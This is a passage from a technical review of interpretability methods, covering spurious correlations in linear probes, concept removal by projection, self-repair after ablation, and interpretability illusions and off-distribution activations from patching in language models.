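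The proof is difficult because each ReLU neuron can be active or inactive, and the solver may have to check many combinations. Kolárik and colleagues therefore fix neurons in the state they have on the given input. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₃ before its ReLU and the input is (1, 1, 3), the sum is 5, so the neuron is active. The solver can then treat the neuron as the sum 2x₁ + x₃. To keep the proof valid for the original network, the explanation must include the condition 2x₁ + x₃ > 0.

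A copied neuron causes no difficulty here because it only repeats a condition. Correlations don't matter either, because the proof covers every input that satisfies the conditions, however rare.

Fixing states also made the proofs much faster. On networks that predict heart-attack risk, the direct method never finished beyond four layers, while the new methods could explain deeper networks. On networks with one to four layers, fixing every neuron gave explanations at least as general as those the solver found when it only tried each neuron's original state first. On some deeper image classifiers, the method that fixes every neuron ran out of time. A hybrid method usually did best or second best. It fixes every neuron except those whose state differs between the input and a slightly altered version that the network classifies differently.

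This guarantee is stronger than NeuCEPT's, but it is of a different kind. The proof shows that the conditions are enough for the prediction, not that the network needed each neuron or that a neuron represents anything in particular. The main experiments used fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer, and a single explanation could take up megabytes, so people need further tools to interpret it.

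## Probes that read a correlated concept instead of the intended one

Concepts that occur together in the data cause a problem that no choice or transformation of neurons can fix. Suppose a layer stores only whether a photograph shows grass, and a researcher trains a probe on it to detect horses. Half of the photographs in the dataset contain a horse, half contain grass, and 90% contain either both or neither. The probe does best by predicting a horse whenever there is grass, so it scores 90% even though the layer doesn't represent horses.

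When a probe reads a correlated concept instead of the intended one, an explanation based on it is wrong even if the probe's answer is right. For example, if a probe for horses responds to a photograph of a horse in a meadow, a researcher may conclude that the network recognised the horse when the layer encoded only the grass.

The probe's 90% score also depends on the correlation. It would score 50% on photographs where the two properties agree half the time, and 0% on a collection of only horses in stables and meadows without horses.

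### When the layer stores both concepts

Even if the layer represented horses well, the probe might still use other features, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that separate units store the intended concept and some other property, and that the concept's own units are enough to classify every training example correctly, so using the other units can't improve accuracy on the training data.

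Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under mild conditions, unpenalized logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on linearly separable data. The best "clean" probe uses only the concept's units. If the other property also correctly separates the few examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, the max-margin probe always gives that property some weight.

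For example, let unit 1 store the concept and unit 2 the other property. Positive examples lie at (1, 1) or (3, −1), and negative examples at (−1, −1) or (−3, 1). A probe that uses only unit 1 classifies all of them correctly, and the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If the probe weights both units equally, all four points are at a distance of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, because their coordinates sum to 2 or −2. No linear probe has a larger margin, so the max-margin probe weights the irrelevant unit as heavily as the relevant one.

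The margin doesn't depend on how many examples lie at each point, so the probe is the same even if all four points are equally common and the two labels agree only half the time. Balancing the labels therefore isn't always enough. Adding examples at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are close to the clean boundary and break the pattern, would make the clean probe the best one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also prove that when the concept occupies a single dimension, a probe uses the other property only if that property separates the closest examples.

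The result guarantees only that the other property's weight isn't zero. That weight could be too small to matter, so one has to measure how much a particular probe relies on that property.

### Testing where the concepts disagree

The most informative examples for this purpose are those where the usual correlation fails, such as a horse without grass or grass without a horse. Kumar, Tan and Sharma call these the minority group and define a classifier's spuriousness score as

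ψ = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|.

Acc is the classifier's accuracy on the minority group, and Acc* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same group. A clean probe for horses is trained only on photographs that all have grass, or all lack it, so that grass can't help it identify horses. A score of 0 means that the probe does as well as the clean one on the minority group, where the correlation fails.

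The horse probe in the opening example gets every minority photograph wrong, so its score is 1, which means it relies completely on grass. The clean probe scores only 50%, which shows that the layer has no information about horses beyond what grass provides.

Accuracy on the two groups also predicts what will happen if the correlation changes. If the concepts agree on a fraction q of new examples, the probe's accuracy will be

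q × Acc(majority) + (1 − q) × Acc(minority),

provided that the examples within each group stay similar. A probe that is 95% accurate on the majority and 45% accurate on the minority scores 90% when q is 0.9, but 70% when q is 0.5. The two accuracies are therefore more useful to publish than the average. Calculating them requires labels for both concepts, so this doesn't protect against a correlated property that nobody thought to label.

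An older check, the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, gives each distinct word a random label. A probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still uses selectivity to discount what a probe could achieve by memorising words. Selectivity can't expose the correlation between grass and horses, because the random labels are unrelated to grass as well.

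### Removing a concept along the probe's direction

Researchers also use probes to remove concepts, for example to stop a classifier from using an author's gender. Null-space projection trains a linear probe for the concept, subtracts each activation's component along the probe's direction, and repeats this with a new probe trained on the result. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues remove a concept this way to test whether a network relies on it. If performance drops, they infer that the network was using the concept.

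If the probe's direction mixes two properties, the projection damages both. In the two-unit example, the direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the projection moves an input at (3, 1) to (1, −1). A classifier that reads only unit 2 never uses the concept, but its answer flips because unit 2 has changed sign. Unit 1 still indicates the concept correctly. A second projection, along the only remaining direction, would erase everything.

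Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that the first projection corrupts the other property in a way later projections can't repair, and that enough projections can destroy all the information in the layer. They tested this on classifiers that removing the concept should not affect. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it had no reason to use the concept, and froze it before applying the projections.

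They used four datasets and varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed. In the first, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Two others consisted of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The fourth was synthetic text, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length.

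On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of agreement, and it fell faster when agreement was higher. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance whenever the labels were correlated, and on both tweet tasks it fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude from these drops that all these classifiers had used the concept.

Removing enough directions will eventually make accuracy collapse, so the results from before the collapse are more informative. Researchers often stop when the main classifier's accuracy starts to drop. By that point, with 80% agreement on the synthetic text, the projections had made the classifier depend on sentence length, which it had ignored before the removal. Changing a sentence's length now moved its predicted probability by about 25%.

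Another method, adversarial removal, trains the network so that a probe can no longer predict the concept. On the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the rate at which the two labels agreed, not to 50%. That accuracy would be expected if only the correlated features remained, as in the grass example, but it is also possible if the concept is still there. The spuriousness score showed that the classifier still used the concept, and on the other three datasets adversarial removal didn't noticeably lower the score.

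### Horse detectors trained without horses

Kumar, Tan and Sharma knew which correlations to look for. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied natural images, where the correlated properties are mostly unknown. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50. Researchers call the direction of such a probe a concept activation vector. For each object, they also built a deliberately misaligned vector:

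1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Apply the probe to further images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from ordinary images without the object.

The training data for the second "horse" probe contains no horses. Probes trained this way, without their target object, averaged 74% accuracy on test images, half of which contained the object, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes trained without the object achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' gain over chance.

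The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the ordinary "car" vector's component along the misaligned one, synthetic images that strongly activate the resulting vector showed much less road and vegetation.

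They conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Given the 74%, accuracy alone is poor evidence that a probe detects the intended object, but it doesn't follow that most of the ordinary probe's accuracy is spurious. The first probe selected the false positives, so the second partly learns to imitate it. That would make their directions similar whatever the first had learned. Some false positives may also look like the object. If a horse probe responds to a donkey, the features the two animals share are real features of horses, not spurious correlates.

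The ordinary probes did better in a test on the network's own predictions. Moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, whereas an irrelevant direction would do so about half the time. The difference between class means gave similar results to the ordinary probe, and the two vectors were usually very close. Replacing probe weights with activation patterns therefore doesn't fix this kind of dependence.

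Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose judging probes by what they call hard accuracy, segmentation scores and augmentation robustness. They also use a map that shows where in an image a probe's evidence comes from. The value at each position is the sum of the products of weights and activations there, plus an equal share of the probe's offset. These values add up to the probe's output for the image, so the map accounts for a single classification.

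These maps showed that a probe for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Requiring the probe to use the same weights at every position made this much less common. Another variant is trained to make the map match an outline of the object. A car probe trained this way relied less on the road and more on shiny metal. Both changes consistently improved the probes' scores on the alignment measures.

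### Four claims about digits

In arithmetic, the dependencies between concepts are known exactly. Calculating 23 × 17 = 391 on paper starts with multiplying the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21. This product determines the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by reading the 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used such calculations to separate four claims that people often infer from one accurate probe.

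They gave two-digit additions and multiplications to three language models, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and analysed only problems that a model answered correctly. They read the residual stream in five layers at the equals sign, just before the answer. The 108 concepts included digits, carries, sums and properties such as parity. They preprocessed the activations in three ways, and each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing method is a "cell".

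| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability: the activations contain information about the concept | Average activations for the concept's values differ more than after shuffling the labels | 1,445 of 1,620 cells (89%), without preprocessing |
| Shape: the activations form a particular curve or surface | A named shape fits better than a smooth curve that never repeats | A ribbon or torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons |
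| Ownership: the shape belongs to this concept | The shape's advantage grows after removing related concepts | 253 of 1,330 cells (19%) |
| Causal use: the output depends on the shape | Ablating the shape's directions changes the answer's score more than ablating random directions | About 42% of 1,330 cells |

To test whether a concept was decodable, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues averaged the activations of all problems with the same value of that concept, such as all problems whose answers end in 1. They kept the directions along which these averages varied more than in 99% of 1,000 random shuffles, and called the concept decodable if at least one direction passed. This criterion is easy to meet, and 155 of the 175 cells that weren't decodable had too few examples to test.

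The directions for different concepts overlapped heavily. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs were more closely aligned than random subspaces of the same size. Overlap is expected when many of the concepts are functions of the same few digits, but it means a successful probe for one concept may be reading another.

For the second claim, they compared six named shapes with a cubic curve. A number's last digit repeats every ten steps while the number itself keeps growing, so a helix is a natural way to represent it. They define a ribbon as a helix whose radius also changes with the value. A torus combines two circles with different periods. They compared the shapes by marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a shape's model, averaged over all its possible parameters, which penalises unnecessary flexibility. The ribbon fitted best in 1,208 of 1,457 cells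 and the torus in 230.

The ribbon is also the most flexible of the six shapes. With thousands of problems in a typical cell, even a small improvement in fit can outweigh the penalty, so the results don't rule out a shape that wasn't among the candidates. They do suggest that a plain circle or helix is too simple.

### Owned and inherited shapes

The ownership test used a list of related concepts, fixed before the experiments, for 46 of the 108 concepts. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues removed the activations' components along the related concepts' directions and fitted the shape again. They called the shape "owned" if its advantage over the cubic curve grew, and "inherited" otherwise. By this rule, 81% of the shapes were inherited.

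This result follows partly from arithmetic. The product of the units digits determines the last digit of the answer, so the average activation for a last digit of 1 is a weighted average of the average activations for the products 1, 21 and 81. The differences between the last digits' averages therefore lie in the space spanned by the products' averages, and removing that space removes them too. This would happen even if the model had a neuron devoted to the last digit, because that neuron's average value would also vary with the product.

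The last digit of a product was therefore inherited in all 30 cells where the test was conclusive. Across both tasks, none of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries were owned. The reasoning isn't conclusive in every case, because the tens digit depends on several related concepts together. An operand also determines its own digits, yet 33 of the 298 shapes for operand digits were owned, presumably because the method keeps only the directions that pass the shuffling test.

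The rule also counts a shape as inherited if the removal reduces its advantage over the cubic curve at all, even if it still fits far better. But a related concept missing from the list could make an inherited shape look owned. The 81% is therefore not an estimate of the share of concepts that lack a representation of their own.

To test causal use, they ablated directions at the equals sign by setting them to their mean. Ablating all of a concept's probe directions lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Ablating only the directions that the shape occupied, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. They counted a shape as causally active if ablating it changed the correct answer's raw score by at least 0.5 more than ablating the same number of random directions. This is an easy comparison, because a few random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain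 very little of the variation.

Owned shapes were causally active in 41% of cells and inherited shapes in 42%. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues don't explain why the rates are so similar, but their ablation method suggests a reason. They ablated the directions of the original shape, without first removing related concepts. For the last digit of 391, these directions also carry information about the product 21. If the model uses the product, ablating them will change the answer whether or not the model also uses the last digit as a separate quantity. Ablating only what remains after removing the related concepts would test more directly whether the model uses the concept itself.

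This is a problem for explanations of single answers. Suppose a researcher claims that the model wrote 391 because certain directions represented the final 1, and supports this with an ablation that makes the answer wrong. The ablation shows that the directions matter, but it is equally good evidence that they represented the product 21.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. They cover 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, since the same concept can pass under several kinds of preprocessing. One is the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's 20th layer, which is 2 + 1 = 3 for 23 + 17. Removing the directions of the two digits nearly doubled the ribbon's advantage, so the digits' separate representations don't account for the ribbon. Ablating the ribbon lowered accuracy by 35.5 points.

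### Orthogonal probe directions

One response to overlapping probes is to make their directions orthogonal. The Gram-Schmidt procedure does this by taking the directions in order and subtracting from each one its components along the earlier ones. Given (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it keeps the first and turns the second into (0, 0.6), which it rescales to (0, 1).

The result depends on which concept comes first. In the layer that stores only grass, the probes for grass and horses point in the same direction. If grass comes first, the procedure correctly leaves nothing of the horse direction. If horses come first, it leaves nothing of the grass direction, although grass is the only property the layer stores. With real data, a little sampling noise would also remain, which would look like a genuine direction after rescaling.

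Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, applied Gram-Schmidt to probe directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The largest absolute cosine similarity afterwards was 0.069. Gram-Schmidt makes any set of directions orthogonal unless one is a combination of the others, so this result doesn't confirm their claim that the orthogonality comes from the model's geometry and not from the procedure. The similarities before the procedure would be the relevant evidence, but the paper doesn't report them.

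Even low similarities before the procedure would be weak evidence, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

The study doesn't show whether orthogonal probes work better either, since its main experiments used the original directions, each the difference between two class means. In these experiments, Palit and colleagues replaced parts of the model with a transcoder, a network that reproduces those parts' outputs using a small number of active features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the predicted token's score. They then ablated the features that contributed to only one of the two scores. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

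| Concept | Probe score before ablation | After ablating probe-only features | Tokens changed | After ablating token-only features | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

The toxicity score fell by more than half, but no predicted token changed. Using this score to explain the next word may therefore mean citing something that had no effect on it. The separation was similar in the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, except that ablating the probe-only features barely changed the truthfulness score. The truthfulness probe in that model was only 55% accurate, so the ablation had little to remove.

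Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts and generate text by separable mechanisms. But part of the separation comes from how they chose the features. A feature that strongly influenced the next token would be in the token's list, so it couldn't be among the probe-only features. When they ablated the features in both lists, the toxicity score fell by 66 points and 38% of the tokens changed. For truthfulness, 67% of the tokens changed. The experiment also measured only the most likely next token, but a representation of toxicity might affect what the model writes several words later.

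Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues see promise in using a procedure like Gram-Schmidt to subtract several misaligned vectors from a probe, but note that this assumes orthogonalising works better than training on more images that are difficult for the probe. The two-unit example supports training on difficult images, because a few examples near the boundary that broke the correlation were enough to make the clean probe the best one. Orthogonalising can only adjust a probe that has already learned the wrong mixture, and it requires knowing which directions to subtract.

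## What goes wrong when dependent parts are cut

A probe can't show whether the network uses a unit, so researchers cut the unit to find out. But the cut can have no effect even though the unit matters, or a large effect through a route the network never uses on real inputs.

### Backups

The output "a or b" is 1 if at least one of two units is 1. When both units are 1, ablating either one alone changes nothing, as in the earlier example with the larger of two values. If the output is instead the average of a and b, ablating either unit has half the effect of ablating both. The units can have exactly the same values in both networks, so on a single input, functional interaction, not correlation, misleads a researcher who cuts one unit at a time.

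Correlation affects how often ablating a changes the output. If a and b are independent fair coin flips, ablating a changes "a or b" on a quarter of inputs, those where a is 1 and b is 0. If b always equals a, ablating a never changes the output. Testing many inputs would therefore reveal the network's use of a when the units are independent, but not when they are copies.

### Self-repair in language models

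Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated these parts by replacing a part's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

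One study compared two measures of a part's importance. The direct effect is how much the part's output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when the part is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disturb later layers.

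Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the preferred token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, so later layers compensated most for the parts that contributed most. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, which an earlier hypothesis had proposed as the cause of backups.

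A backup part can have no effect on the output until the part it backs up is cut. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model in which a later part adds 0 to the output as long as an earlier unit has its normal value u, and adds u if it doesn't. On real inputs the later part is always 0, so it is statistically independent of every other unit, and researchers could not tell from recorded activations that it can replace the earlier one.

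Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer, on ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the output that remains after the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average.

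On individual tokens, self-repair ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A researcher explaining a single prediction therefore can't correct the result by assuming that self-repair made up for 70% of the damage.

Some of the repair doesn't involve any later attention head or MLP. Before computing its scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks everything else less than before. If the factor was S before the ablation and S′ after it, the change in the correct token's score is

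(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original score is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Without the rescaling it would change by −0.5, so the rescaling repairs 0.19. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Dependence between components makes this problem worse. Suppose a head's output has length 1 and the rest of the stream has length 10. If the two point the same way, setting the head to zero shrinks the stream's length from 11 to 10, a ratio of 1.1. If they are orthogonal, the length shrinks from √101 to 10, a ratio of about 1.005. Orthogonality therefore reduces this kind of repair but doesn't eliminate it.

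Layers also counteract one another in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or reinforced each other. Two independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine similarity as low as −0.1.

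When researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer therefore also removes part of the correction that follows it. If two adjacent contributions have equal length and a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first, so the model may lose only 80% of what the ablated layer wrote. The next layer completely cancelled some directions, so ablating along them could have little lasting effect on the residual stream, even if that layer had used the information before removing it.

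GPT-2 shows no such pattern between adjacent layers, although researchers first found backup heads there. The two phenomena are therefore at least partly separate.

### An effect through an unused route

Cuts can also make a unit look important when it isn't. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 encodes a feature as 1 or −1, but nothing later in the network uses it. Coordinate 2 feeds directly into the output but is 0 on every input.

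Suppose a researcher patches the activation (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The readings along this direction are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). The patched activation is (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. This rise comes from changing coordinate 2, which the network never uses, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the feature to the output. Patching coordinate 1, coordinate 2, or both together leaves the output unchanged.

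The two coordinates are orthogonal, and they are statistically independent because one of them is constant. But the reading along the diagonal always equals the reading along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), and their effects on the output normally cancel. The patch changes only one of these readings, so the effects no longer cancel.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and reports a case in GPT-2 Small. In sentences where, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody, the model correctly fills in "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributed little.

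They searched that MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended, here by making the model prefer "John". GPT-2's score for the correct name normally exceeds its score for the other by about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1. The table shows how much each patch reduced this gap. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

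| Patched part | Reduction of the gap | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the component that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the component that later weights ignore | 0% | 0% |
| All neurons of this MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the component that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
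| Only the component that those heads ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so the weights that follow map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The learned direction had large components both inside and outside this null space. The null-space component differed more between the two sentence types, but only the other component could change the output, as in the two-coordinate example. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the null-space component made little difference.

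Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model. When they replaced the weights of this MLP with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect of a learned direction is therefore poor evidence that the MLP has learned anything about the task. They also used DAS to change factual answers in GPT-2 XL, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. That effect disappeared when they removed the ignored component.

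### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" and regard these results as discoveries about distributed representations. Real inputs cause variation in many directions, including some that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a component that those weights ignore.

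Wu and colleagues' main example is a network with three hidden neurons that Makelov and colleagues introduced. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron obviously carries x to the output. If its value for an input of 1 is replaced with its value for an input of 5, the network outputs 5, as expected. But when the component of this direction that has no effect on the output is removed before patching, Wu and colleagues calculate an output of only 1.8. The test for an illusion would then reject the obviously correct direction.

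This calculation doesn't rescale the remaining component to length 1, which patching along a direction normally requires. Rescaling gives the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues claim it would make the problem worse. The supposedly illusory direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also gives 5 after the same steps, because the output depends on only one direction and both candidates reduce to it. The test therefore can't distinguish the candidates in this network, though not for the reason given in the reply. GPT-2's MLP has hundreds of output dimensions, so the test is more informative there.

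They also doubt the experimental evidence. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the predictions, which they read as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on another model, DAS directions produced the intended output about 85% of the time. The gap between two scores can also halve without changing the prediction, for example if a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so one component that halves the gap is significant.

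The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may make the model return the other answer without representing anything about landmarks or cities.

Patching all the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the MLP as a whole didn't carry the signal that the learned direction appeared to carry. Wu and colleagues also found hardly any position information in the MLP. A researcher who explained the output using only the effect of the learned direction would have credited the wrong part of the network.

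### Activations that never occur

No real input could produce the patched activation (0, 1). Cuts can create such activations when they change one unit but leave the units that depend on it unchanged.

Suppose two units have Gaussian values with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and both are at 2. Cutting the second unit by setting it to its mean gives (2, 0). Each value is ordinary by itself, but the combination is rare. When distance from the centre is adjusted for the correlation, 11% of real activations are at least as far out as (2, 2), but only 0.4% are at least as far out as (2, 0). If the units were independent, the cut would instead produce a more typical combination, since the figures would be 1.8% for (2, 2) and 13.5% for (2, 0).

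Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove more generally that, with enough patches, patching can produce points outside the shape that the activations fill. The only exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because there every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. For example, if the activations fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

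They then examined three common methods in language models: moving activations along the difference between two means, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and DAS. In each case, the changed activations differed more from the natural ones than natural activations differed from one another. This suggests that the problem is common, though one experiment per method can't show how common. They also point out that this doesn't necessarily make the methods' conclusions wrong.

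A change to a layer's activations doesn't affect the output if later layers don't respond to it. If h is the activation vector, W the next weight matrix and v a vector with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, however unusual h + v is. A change can also be harmless in a direction that later layers do respond to, for instance if they use only the sign of a value and the cut moves it from 1 to 3. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the output may still affect an intermediate layer and so invalidate an explanation of what that layer does.

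Interventions are harmful when they activate pathways that real inputs don't use. They can also alter behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. For example, an intervention might produce the right answer on the test prompts but a wrong one in another context.

To reduce these problems, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS's training objective that keeps the patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this term reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. A version restricted to the directions that affect behaviour also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks. Neither version separates harmful changes from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues present the method as a first step.

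### Catching right answers with the wrong mechanism

Nobody knows in advance which successful cuts in a real model rely on an unused pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted pathway switches on only if an activation's value along some direction exceeds the highest value found on any test prompt. The pathway stays off on those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers, but an intervention can switch it on.

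The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathways off and ran the model again. If an intervention that had succeeded now failed, it had worked through the wrong mechanism. They applied this check to about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. One obvious detector measures how far the changed activation is from the nearest natural one. On the pronoun task it scored 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. It never exceeded 0.62 on either task.

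In a small synthetic network, a nearest-neighbour detector flagged activations that were far from normal ones. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of harmful interventions, it also flagged 95% of harmless changes in directions the network ignores, so an unusual activation isn't necessarily a problem. Distance can also miss harmful cuts, because an activation can look normal at the cut and still cause problems later in the network.

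Liu and Chen propose a detector that repeats the intervention while keeping every neuron in the later layers within its range on real inputs with the same output. If much of the decision disappears, the intervention probably relied on unnatural activity. The detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

Checking neurons one at a time worked much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. An improved version, which first moves each layer's activation towards combinations seen on real inputs, scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task. The original check can't detect violations of the dependence between neurons, and even the improved version isn't reliable.

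Training an intervention makes the problem more likely. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the easily visible kind. In 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task, these pathways supplied more than half of the decision. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share of successes to below 5%. Because the pathways were planted, these figures don't measure how often ordinary models contain such convenient pathways.

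In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. On the verb task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for a version of DAS that couldn't use the genuine direction. The low figures suggest that pathways depending on out-of-range neurons are rare in GPT-2 and Pythia, but this check would miss many pathways that depend only on unusual combinations of values within the normal range.

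### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned MLP direction in GPT-2 had a much larger effect than the whole MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do this. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

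(w·d)(d·Δ).

For a complete set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way. In the two-coordinate example, one diagonal has an effect of 1 and the other has an effect of −1, so patching the whole activation has no effect.

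When w·Δ is positive, the direction with the largest effect for a single pair of inputs lies halfway between w and Δ. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, this effect is (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times that of the whole, which is three times at about 78°. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect favours such directions, whether or not they represent the concept more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. On a movie-review task, where the answer changes between "great" and "terrible", DAS produced 3.0 times this effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B and between 2.0 and 4.8 times across six small models. They then changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it. Across fourteen models, this brought the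 effect close to that of replacing the whole input.

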